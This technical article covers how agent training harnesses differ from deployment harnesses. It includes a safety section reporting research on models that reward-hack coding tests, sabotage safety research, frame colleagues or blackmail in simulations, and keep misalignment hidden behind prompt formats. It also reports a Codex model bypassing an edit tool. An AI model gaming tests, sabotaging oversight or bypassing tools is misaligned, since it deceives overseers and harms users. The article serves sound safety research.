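The choice depends on how likely the agent is to leave its training harness and on what variety costs if it stays. Let q be the probability that it stays, a the points that variety costs there, and b the points that variety gains elsewhere. Training in one harness is the better choice if

q × a > (1 − q) × b, which means q > b / (a + b).

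For the 30-billion-parameter model above, *a* was 0.2 points and *b* was 3.6 points in Claude Code. On those figures, a team should train in a single harness only if it is about 95 percent sure that the agent will stay there. But 0.2 points is too small to measure reliably. If training in a mixture of harnesses lowered the score in the home harness by 5 points, the threshold would fall to 42 percent. A team can estimate *a* by training two small models, one in the home harness and one in a mixture, and testing both in the home harness.

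If the agent will be deployed in one fixed harness, the team should finish that harness before the main training run and train on the inputs it actually produces, including its summaries and error messages. The training inputs need to include any information the agent should use at deployment. Even a fixed harness gets updates, so it makes sense to vary tool names and groupings in some of the examples. A harness doesn't count as fixed if the vendor can change its tools without notice.

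When an agent will be deployed in several known harnesses, the best-supported approach is to collect rollouts in all of them. Reformatting trajectories from one harness takes less work, but the agent won't see the other harnesses' workflows or the mistakes it tends to make there. The team should also check each harness's score separately, since an average could hide a result like the 20.9 in OpenClaw.

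An agent meant for unknown harnesses needs to train in harnesses that vary in history handling and workflow as well as format. The evidence supports a modest, balanced set rather than every possible combination, and it seems worthwhile to include at least one demanding harness. To test the agent, the team should keep one complete, independently built harness out of training. The drop from a 10.5-point advantage to a 3.6-point one suggests that new combinations of familiar parts are too easy a test. If one customer's or product's harness later becomes the main target, a short period of further training in it can recover some of the benefit of having trained in it from the start.

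## Can the harness be adapted to the model instead?

Teams that build products on commercial models usually can't retrain them, and a team with its own model may not want to repeat training for every harness. Both can instead present tools and instructions in the form the model was trained on, then convert its calls into the format their system needs. This brings the deployment rendering f′ closer to the training rendering f without changing the model's parameters.

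File editing is a common example. OpenAI trains its models to edit files by writing a patch, which lists the lines to remove and add, while Anthropic trains its models to replace one exact string with another. *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz's account of work at Cursor, reports that either kind of model can use either tool, but uses more reasoning tokens and makes more mistakes with the unfamiliar one. Cursor therefore gives each model the edit format it was trained on.

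GitHub Copilot does the same in Microsoft's VS Code editor. *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code* (Kasper, 2026) adds that different versions of Claude get different system prompts, and that Gemini models need reminders to call a tool instead of describing the call. Neither account gives figures for how much this helps.

### Cursor's changes for the Codex models

OpenAI's Codex models learned to do most of their work through a shell. When GPT-5.1-Codex-Max struggled with an edit in Cursor, it sometimes bypassed the edit tool and wrote the file with a short Python script, which was less safe. Cursor adapted its harness by giving its tools names and definitions closer to shell commands such as `rg`, a text search program, and by telling the model to prefer a tool over the equivalent command.

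Another tool, `read_lints`, returns warnings from programs that check code for likely errors. Describing the tool wasn't enough to make the model use it, so Cursor added an explicit instruction to call it after substantive edits and check the files the model had just changed.

The model also couldn't address the user until the end of its turn, so Cursor deleted every instruction about talking to the user mid-task. Cursor reports that the final code improved. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* similarly warns that asking for plans or status updates can make these models stop early. But from GPT-5.3-Codex onwards, developers can prompt for such updates, so an adaptation for one version may not suit the next.

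Even a sensible instruction can backfire. Cursor once told the model to preserve tokens, and the model then abandoned some ambitious tasks as wasteful. OpenAI trains its models to give the system prompt priority over the user's messages, so a general instruction to save tokens could override a user's specific request.

Cursor gives no scores for these changes, although it did measure the effect of removing reasoning traces.

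### How Cursor measures a change

Heule and Katz run offline tests on public benchmarks and on Cursor's own, CursorBench. They also run online tests, in which they give different users different versions of the harness and compare the results. One online measure, the Keep Rate, is the share of the agent's code that remains in the user's project after a fixed time. For another, a language model reads the user's next message. A request for a new feature suggests that the agent succeeded, while a pasted error report suggests that it didn't.

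These measures reflect real use, but a user can keep code without noticing that it has a bug. Teams can still use the measures to avoid useless changes. For example, Cursor tried a more expensive model for summarising histories but dropped the idea because the difference in quality was negligible.

Cursor also tracks failed tool calls, with a separate baseline for each tool and model. A 3 percent rate of invalid arguments might be normal for one model but a sign of a new format mismatch for another, and a shared average could hide the mismatch.

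### Translating one tool call

Suppose a model learned an edit tool that takes a file path, an old string and a new string. It now has to use Pi, a small open-source harness whose edit tool accepts a list of replacements. A translation layer between them could handle an edit as follows (the results are invented).

| Part | Model's side | System's side |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | `Edit` | `edit` |
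| Arguments | `{"file_path": "app.py", "old_string": "retries = 3", "new_string": "retries = 5"}` | `{"path": "app.py", "edits": [{"oldText": "retries = 3", "newText": "retries = 5"}]}` |
| Result | `The file app.py has been updated.` | `{"ok": true, "replacements": 1}` |

The layer renames the tool, moves the arguments into the new structure and rewrites the result in the wording the model was trained on. At the next step, it also has to put the model's original call back into the history. Otherwise the history would show the model calling a tool that isn't on its list.

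Claude Code seems to contain a small layer of this kind. *Better Models*, a blog post whose author inspected the program's compressed code, reports that the edit tool accepts `old_str` as well as `old_string`, and `path` as well as `file_path`. The tool also silently drops fields it doesn't recognise.

Pi rejects such fields, and newer Claude models sometimes add them. In one user's long session, Claude Opus 4.8's edits failed around 20 percent of the time because it added invented fields such as `requireUnique`. The replacement text was correct in every invalid call the author inspected. Older Claude models didn't do this. The author suspects that Anthropic trains newer models in Claude Code or something similar, where a stray field doesn't reduce the reward. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm this, but if true, it's the same problem that lenient parsers cause in public RL frameworks.

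Strict mode, in which the server prevents the model from generating any field outside the schema, eliminated the failures in the author's tests. Dropping unknown fields would also let the edits through, but it would discard even those fields that expressed an important condition.

### What translation leaves unchanged

Some layers translate only the protocol between a harness and a model provider. *Skill Roulette* (2026) uses one, OpenRouter, to run an OpenAI model in Claude Code and an Anthropic model in Codex. The model receives valid requests, but the tools still come from the other vendor's harness.

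Renaming a tool does not change the input format it requires or the amount of text the harness returns, and a model may still be unable to call it. *kw-bench* (2026) reports that another company's model could not call Codex's patch tool at all through the route tested. This may be because the tool's input, as OpenAI describes it, is free text that follows a grammar, not JSON. The amount of text the harnesses returned to the model over a run also varied, from 277,000 characters in one to 6.78 million in Claude Code, partly because Claude Code presented PDF pages as images.

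Edit formats are hard to translate because they specify locations differently. If `retries = 3` appears twice in a file, a patch can identify the right line by the lines around it, but a replacement that gives only that text is ambiguous, so a translation layer would have to guess or return an error. It is safer to give the model the edit tool it was trained with and apply its edits directly, as Cursor does.

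A translation layer also can't supply a plan that the model never wrote. Thangarajah and colleagues attribute much of the loss that remained after DCAS translated the requests and replies to unfamiliar planning conventions. A harness can add a planning step, but that changes the agent's workflow rather than just translating its messages.

Conversation history causes a similar difficulty when a user switches models mid-conversation. Cursor changes the prompts and tools to suit the new model, but the history still contains the old model's tool calls. Heule and Katz add an instruction for the new model not to use tools that appear only in that history. They have also tried summarising the conversation when the user switches, but a summary can lose important details. They generally recommend staying with one model throughout a conversation.

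### When the harness changes again

An adaptation can stop working when the harness is updated, and harnesses are updated far more often than models are retrained. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted releases of five open-source harnesses. OpenCode averaged 18 a week, Codex 12.4, Gemini CLI 10.3, Qwen Code 10 and OpenHands CLI 1.5. The VS Code editor, an older and much larger program, averaged 0.8. Most coding harnesses also update themselves or press the user to update, so the model's input can change without anyone responsible for the model deciding to change it.

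The researchers then ran one fixed Qwen model in 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, with two attempts at each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The share of tasks solved varied between 23 and 39 percent, with no significant trend. Token use rose by more than 70 percent, from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest.

Some of the variation in scores is chance. The two attempts at a task disagreed 12.3 percent of the time, which implies that run-to-run variation alone gives each release's score a standard error of about 2.5 points. Even if all 35 releases were equally good, the best and worst would typically differ by about 10 points. The observed range of 16 points suggests that some releases really differed, but the study is weak evidence about any particular one. Ben Sghaier and colleagues go too far when they say the close agreement between runs rules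 out randomness as an explanation.

The rise in token use is clearer. Between two releases a day apart, it rose 52 percent while the share of tasks solved stayed at 26 percent. The update rewrote the search tools and changed how the harness formatted tool results. It passed every automated test because the tests checked whether the code worked, not how the agent behaved. Across all releases, declines in quality were most often associated with changes to the code that communicates with the model and the code that manages its history, both of which help determine the model's input.

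A team with a fine-tuned agent can avoid such surprises by pinning the harness to the version used in training. But the study tested only one general model, so it doesn't show whether such updates harm fine-tuned agents' performance more than a general model's.

### The length limit in Claude Code

A single line in the system prompt can lower quality even when the harness and model come from the same company. Anthropic found that its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote a lot, so it added length limits to Claude Code's prompt. The limits were 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more detail.

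Several weeks of internal testing found no regressions, and Anthropic released the change on April 16, 2026. While investigating user complaints, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic reverted the change on April 20.

Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks that evaluation contained, but such a small drop is easy to miss. If two versions of a prompt give different outcomes on 13 percent of tasks, it takes about 580 tasks for a 3-point difference to reach two standard errors. A drop on one evaluation out of many could also be due to chance, though that is less likely because both models showed it.

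Anthropic has since introduced several checks:

- It runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continues to test the effect of individual lines.
- It restricts a change meant for one model to that model.
- If a change might reduce the model's intelligence, Anthropic tests it for longer, on more evaluations, and releases it gradually.

VS Code's developers have built a similar check into their review process. When someone proposes a change to a core tool or a system prompt, a label on the proposal triggers a process that builds that version of the agent, runs a benchmark and posts a link to the results before the change is merged.

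### Is a model's own harness the best one?

Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for coding agents, found in several tests that a model did better in another harness than in the one its developer built, which is not what we might expect if familiar inputs help. The company's benchmark has 200 tasks in which an agent restores missing code in real projects. *GPT-5.5 Sets a New Code Security Record with Cursor, not Codex* (Plate, April 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 produced working code on 61.5 percent of tasks in Codex, its developer's harness, and 87.2 percent in Cursor.

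The company later found that some agents had copied existing fixes or recalled them from training. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) gives revised scores of 62.6 and 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5. The table also includes revised scores for five Claude models from *Claude Sonnet 5 with Cursor* (Compagna, 2026).

| Model | Developer's own harness | Cursor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.6 | 84.9 |
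| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2 | 84.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5 | 79.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7 | 75.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.8 | 72.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.2 | 63.1 |

The differences for Opus 4.7 and 4.8 are less than one standard error. GPT-5.5's 22-point gap is far too large to be chance, but its cause is uncertain. Plate examined 30 tasks that GPT-5.5 failed in Codex but that at least one other combination of model and harness solved. GPT-5.4 had also failed 16 of them in Codex, which Plate takes as a sign of a limitation in the harness. The two models could equally share a weakness, and Endor Labs reports no Cursor run for GPT-5.4 that could help separate the two explanations. The 30 tasks also can't be the full list, because the published percentages fit 179 scored tasks, which means GPT-5.5 passed at least 46 tasks in Cursor that it failed in Codex.

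Time limits explain much of Sonnet 5's result in Cursor. It timed out on 65 of 200 tasks on the first attempt, compared with 20 in Claude Code, because it needed more turns. Before the corrections for cheating, roughly nine in ten of the attempts that produced a patch without timing out passed. But the tasks it finished in time were probably easier, so this doesn't show that more time would have closed the gap.

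Timeouts explain less of Fable 5's result. In *Claude Fable 5, take two*, Compagna attributes most of that gap to better patches. However, during the test Cursor served a mix of versions with and without reasoning, so the two harnesses weren't running quite the same model.

Cursor already gives each model the edit format from its training, so these tests compare two harnesses that have both been adapted to the model, not familiar tools with unfamiliar ones. The newest results from Endor Labs don't settle which harness is better either. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reports 87.2 percent for Fable 5.1 in Claude Code and 82.1 percent for GPT-6 Astra in Codex, but gives no Cursor scores for either model.

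Researchers who don't sell these harnesses have mostly found small differences. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) estimated the length of tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 could complete, and found no significant advantage for Claude Code or Codex over METR's general-purpose harnesses. In Arjmandi's *Harness or Model?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8 percent of 80 private tasks in Anthropic's harness and 50.0 percent in a neutral one. GPT-5.5 scored 55.6 percent in OpenAI's harness and 54.4 percent in the neutral one. These averages may hide opposite effects, since Opus did worse in Anthropic's harness on repository tasks but better on programming contests, although Arjmandi noticed this split only after seeing the data.

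In *EverydayBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna completed 32 percent of 77 everyday digital tasks in Codex, its developer's harness, compared with 22 percent in Goose, 21 percent in Pi and 13 percent in Qwen Code. Codex's lead is about three standard errors over Qwen Code, and between one and two over Goose and Pi.

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. They also repeated runs with nothing changed, a control that most such comparisons lack. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13 percent of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same harness. On a larger set of tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in the other two harnesses.

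Large differences did appear for particular models. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other harnesses. Liu and Han link this to OpenCode not continuing replies that reached the output limit. A team may be able to fix such a problem by changing a setting, but it first needs to test on enough tasks to notice it. A test with 45 tasks detects a difference of a dozen points only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks detects a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

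## When does a difference between training and deployment help or harm safety?

Behaviour that an agent learns in one format can stay partly tied to that format. For example, an agent may keep writing `click` after a website has renamed the action, and so fail at its task. An agent that refuses harmful requests only in the format its developers used to teach refusal may carry out a harmful task in another format. But a difference in format can improve safety if the behaviour that fails to carry over is one the developers didn't want.

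### Refusals that don't reach the tool call

Developers have mostly taught models safety in conversation, where a model refuses by writing a sentence. Gupta, Saha and colleagues tested whether such refusals carry over to tool calls in *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026). They wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, with one version of each for ordinary chat and another for a model with tools such as `change_grade`. They used fixed rules to flag unsafe calls, such as one that entered "skip_approval" where an approval ticket was required.

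| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, all requests | Unsafe call, requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 11.2% | 9.8% |

Qwen's refusals in chat were a poor guide to its actions. It made unsafe tool calls for 52 percent of the requests it had refused in chat and, as the other columns imply, about 62 percent of those it hadn't. For Llama, the figures were 23 and 48 percent, so its refusals carried over to its actions more often. Command R's low rate of unsafe calls is weak evidence that it is safe, because it called a tool for only 11 percent of the harmful requests and every call was unsafe.

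The format may not explain the whole gap, because the versions for models with tools also named particular tools, which changed the wording. Gupta and colleagues also found that an internal signal associated with refusal was weaker with tools in four of the five models. Restoring the signal prevented 13 to 90 percent of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports a similar failure in models that control robots.

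### Safety training that repairs only the chat behaviour

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) found that safety training on chat-like prompts made a misaligned model behave well in chat-like tests, but the misalignment persisted on agentic tasks. Before this safety training, the researchers had given the model knowledge of ways to cheat on coding tests, either through synthetic documents or in its prompt, and then trained it by RL on coding tasks where cheating earned reward. The model learned to cheat and also misbehaved in unrelated ways, for example by sabotaging safety research.

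*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the first part of the experiment with open models. Most of the models learned to cheat, but broader misalignment was inconsistent. One of the most misaligned, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, gave misaligned answers to 2.5 percent of a set of simple questions. In a simulated office where it could gain influence by framing a colleague for misconduct, it did so in 65 percent of trials. Questions alone would have missed most of this misalignment. But a control model that couldn't cheat also drifted towards misalignment, so cheating may not explain all of the effect.

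The format of a prompt can be enough to bring back misaligned behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and harmless chat. Even when 90 percent of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4 percent of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 25 percent when the system prompt asked for the answer inside a Python template, which resembled the coding examples.

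They also trained a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. The misalignment rate with the Python template fell to 0.41 percent, still about ten times the rate without the template. At 0.41 percent, a tester would need about 730 responses to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one misaligned one.

### Teaching safety to agents

In its May 2026 post *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic reports that the alignment data for Claude 4 was mostly ordinary chat data, which included no agentic tool use. It considers gaps in this safety training largely responsible for the models' harmful actions, such as blackmail, in simulated agent tasks. According to The Jerusalem Post, Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards have scored perfectly on those tasks. A later study on Anthropic's blog still found concerning behaviour in new simulated deployments, so a perfect score on one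 set of scenarios doesn't show that an agent is safe in others.

Safety training data doesn't always have to resemble the agent's tasks. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of Anthropic's post, reports that 3 million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens resembling the evaluation. It also reports that training on responses that included ethical reasoning reduced blackmail from 22 to 3 percent, while the same responses without the reasoning reduced it to 15 percent. The format may matter less if the model learns a reason that applies in both training and deployment.

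Safety training on text does not reliably transfer to tool use. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained several models to refuse in text, with no tool calls in the data. Three combinations of model and training recipe gave evidence of safer tool use and kept at least 94.9 percent of legitimate calls. But Llama-3.2-3B kept only 80.7 percent, and two other models stopped calling tools for harmless requests.

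The alternative is to train on the agent's own actions. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studied tasks where an ordinary request carries a risk, such as freeing disk space without deleting important files. As released, all 19 open models tested did poorly on safety. They typically acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information.

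Plaut then trained four models to prefer safer trajectories over less safe ones, and afterwards trained them again for helpfulness alone. The measure of what survived was

persistence = [S(safety, then helpfulness) − S(helpfulness only)] / [S(safety only) − S(helpfulness only)],

where S is the safety score after the training named in brackets. On average, 84 percent of the gain survived. The safer models were also less helpful, even though the training data included trajectories that scored well on both measures. Another language model simulated the tools, so real tools might give different results.

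Other methods teach an agent when to act as well as when to refuse. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes one that combines refusals of harmful tasks with complete tool-use trajectories for harmless ones. Another uses RL to teach an agent to carry out safe requests, refuse malicious ones and ask for confirmation before sensitive actions.

Teams need more than one safety test for agents. In *SIGMA* (2026), one training method reduced the rate of harmful actions in scenarios such as blackmail from 79.1 to 35.3 percent. But on AgentHarm, a separate benchmark of harmful agent tasks, the model trained with that method had a harm score of 26.0, slightly worse than the original model's 22.6.

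### Adding a safety prompt only after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that a deliberate difference between training and deployment can prevent much of this damage. They fine-tuned chat models on school maths problems, with or without a prompt telling the model to be safe, then tested each version with and without the prompt. They measured harm as the percentage of 400 harmful requests whose responses received the most harmful rating.

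| Safety prompt in training | Safety prompt in deployment | Llama 2: harm | Llama 2: maths | GPT-3.5: harm | GPT-3.5: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 11.0 | 33.4 | 22.8 | 72.7 |
| Yes | Yes | 18.1 | 33.5 | 27.0 | 73.1 |
| Yes | No | 6.8 | 31.6 | 36.3 | 71.0 |
| No | Yes | 1.1 | 30.0 | 4.5 | 72.4 |

Adding the safety prompt only in deployment worked best for both models, though it lowered maths scores by 3.5 points for Llama 2 and less than one point for GPT-3.5. Adding it only in training gave GPT-3.5 its worst safety result, so a difference between training and deployment doesn't by itself make a model safer. Training with one safety prompt and deploying with another also left the models noticeably less safe.

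A plausible explanation is that fine-tuning makes the model more willing to answer anything in the training layout. If every example includes the safety prompt, that prompt becomes part of the layout and becomes less effective. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge they don't know the mechanism.

Adding examples of refusals to the training data nearly eliminated the failures on direct requests, but it worked less well on harmful requests disguised as maths problems. Llama 2 trained with these refusals complied with 12 of 100 disguised requests when the safety prompt was used in both training and deployment, and with 4 when it was used only in deployment.

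Adding a safety prompt in deployment works less well when the training data demonstrates the unwanted behaviour. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on solutions that cheated on coding tests. A safety prompt in deployment reduced cheating less than any of the inoculation prompts they tried.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training inputs, then leaves it out in deployment. Wichers and colleagues trained a Qwen model on solutions that hard-coded the answer to the visible test instead of solving the problem. The added instruction asked for code that would pass only that test. Without the instruction, the model cheated less and wrote correct programs more often than one trained on the same solutions with ordinary requests. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so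 the effect doesn't come simply from changing the prompt.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, showed the effect with languages. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers, half in Spanish and half in French, and the model answered other questions in Spanish about 60 percent of the time. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to only the Spanish training examples, the trained model reliably answered in French when tested without that instruction.

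The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model's general habits less. Suppose the model would cheat with probability 0.02 after an ordinary request and 0.60 after a request to cheat. For a single choice trained with the usual log loss, the push towards cheating is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of cheating. The request to cheat reduces 1 − p from 0.98 to 0.40, and the model can still associate what it learns with the instruction.

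Tan and colleagues tested this by teaching a model that a persona called Alice writes in capitals. Prompts that relied on invented associations like this one worked as inoculation only after the model had learned the association. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually protected better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings. A project member later suggested in a discussion of *Inoculation prompting* that the instruction makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training no longer strengthens a cheating persona.

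Inoculation prompting can also reduce broader misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong instruction lowered the rate from 6.6–7.3 percent to 0.2–0.3 percent in three 6.9-billion-parameter models.

Results with RL are less consistent. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. When a prompt described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but in other tests it was about as aligned as models that had never learned to cheat. Putting the same message in documents before RL, rather than in a prompt, made the model more misaligned than using no inoculation. Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit from inoculation prompts in their RL experiments, although they did only one run per prompt.

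### What inoculation can leave behind

Putting the same instruction in every training example can make good behaviour, as well as bad, depend on that instruction. Riché and Warncke call this conditionalization in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026). They found that varying the wording can recover some of the good behaviour but often allows more of the bad behaviour too. The sports task in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) shows this trade-off for a Qwen model.

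| Use of the instruction | Leakage of unwanted trait (0–1) | Wanted trait retained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.887 | 89.7% |
| Every example, same wording | 0.285 | 19.3% |
| Every example, varied wording | 0.645 | 71.7% |
| Only examples with the unwanted trait | 0.137 | 96.2% |

The last approach needs a reliable way to identify the bad examples. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tested both kinds of labelling error and found that omitting the instruction from bad examples increased leakage at every error rate tested, while mistakenly adding it to good ones made comparatively little difference. A team that is unsure about an example should therefore usually include the instruction.

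The unwanted behaviour can return when a prompt resembles the training instruction. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that taught it to identify as Hitler when a question included a particular formatting request. Without an inoculation prompt during training, it did so in 31 percent of the relevant tests. They also trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven did so at most 1 percent of the time without a system prompt, but restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100 percent. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", triggered the persona at a substantial rate. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, except when the test prompt was very similar to the one used in training.

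On-policy data reduced misalignment in one experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers. With the original instruction restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 11.6 percent of unrelated questions after training on its own wrong answers, and 21.6 percent after training on another model's. On-policy data didn't help Qwen3-32B in a similar test.

Sometimes the inoculation instruction fails to draw out the unwanted behaviour. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) suggests that safety training may cause this by making the original model refuse harmful instructions. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that inoculation also rarely taught models to give the right answer, which they need to do as well as stop agreeing with a user's false claim.

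### Removing a prompt so that its effect remains

Context distillation also removes a prompt, but it aims to keep the behaviour the prompt produced. For example, a developer might tell a model to ask before deleting files, record its responses, and then train it on those responses with the instruction removed. The model learns to ask even without the instruction. MiniMax did something similar when it left some of the expert advice out of M2's application-building examples.

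*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) combines this idea with on-policy distillation. The student responds without the extra prompt, but the teacher scores the response with that prompt in its context, so the student's training and deployment inputs can match exactly. By contrast, if a harness accidentally drops an instruction that was present throughout training, the agent receives an unfamiliar input and may lose the behaviour tied to that instruction.

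| Case | Prompt in training input | Prompt in deployment | Intended or likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context distillation | No | No | Wanted behaviour becomes the default |
| Inoculation prompting | Yes | No | Unwanted behaviour stays tied to the prompt |
| Safety prompt added later | No | Yes | The prompt keeps its force |
| Accidental removal | Yes | No | Wanted behaviour may be lost |

Inoculation and accidental removal change the input in the same way. The difference is whether the behaviour tied to the missing prompt was wanted.

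*When Context Returns* (2026) found that restoring a prompt that had been distilled into a model lowered accuracy in most of the settings tested, and sometimes turned correct answers into wrong ones. So a team that distils its safety instructions shouldn't assume that leaving them in the system prompt is harmless.

### Making a deliberate difference safely

A deliberate difference is sound if the team has a stated reason for it, limits it to one part of the input and tests the result in the deployment format. If a coding agent's training data includes solutions that cheat, the team could add an inoculation instruction to just those examples and keep the template, tool schema and rest of the system prompt the same as in deployment. A token comparison should then show that the instruction is the only difference.

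The finished agent needs tests for both cheating and ordinary task success, run in the production harness with its real system prompt. Comparing it with a model trained on the same data without the instruction would show what the instruction changed. The tests should include paraphrases and opposites of the instruction, and layouts that resemble the bad examples. Even if 300 runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 1 percent.

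The team also needs to know who controls the deployment input. If customers can write their own system prompts, they might accidentally use words close to the inoculation instruction. An unusual cue makes this less likely. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, adding a password to the selective method reduced the rate at which cues triggered the unwanted trait in Qwen from 32.1 to 4.0 percent.

If a model's safety depends on a prompt being present in deployment, anyone who can remove the prompt also removes its protection. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that ties safe responses to a secret prefix of 150 random tokens, which the provider adds to every request. The method can't protect an open model that users run themselves, because they can leave out the prefix.
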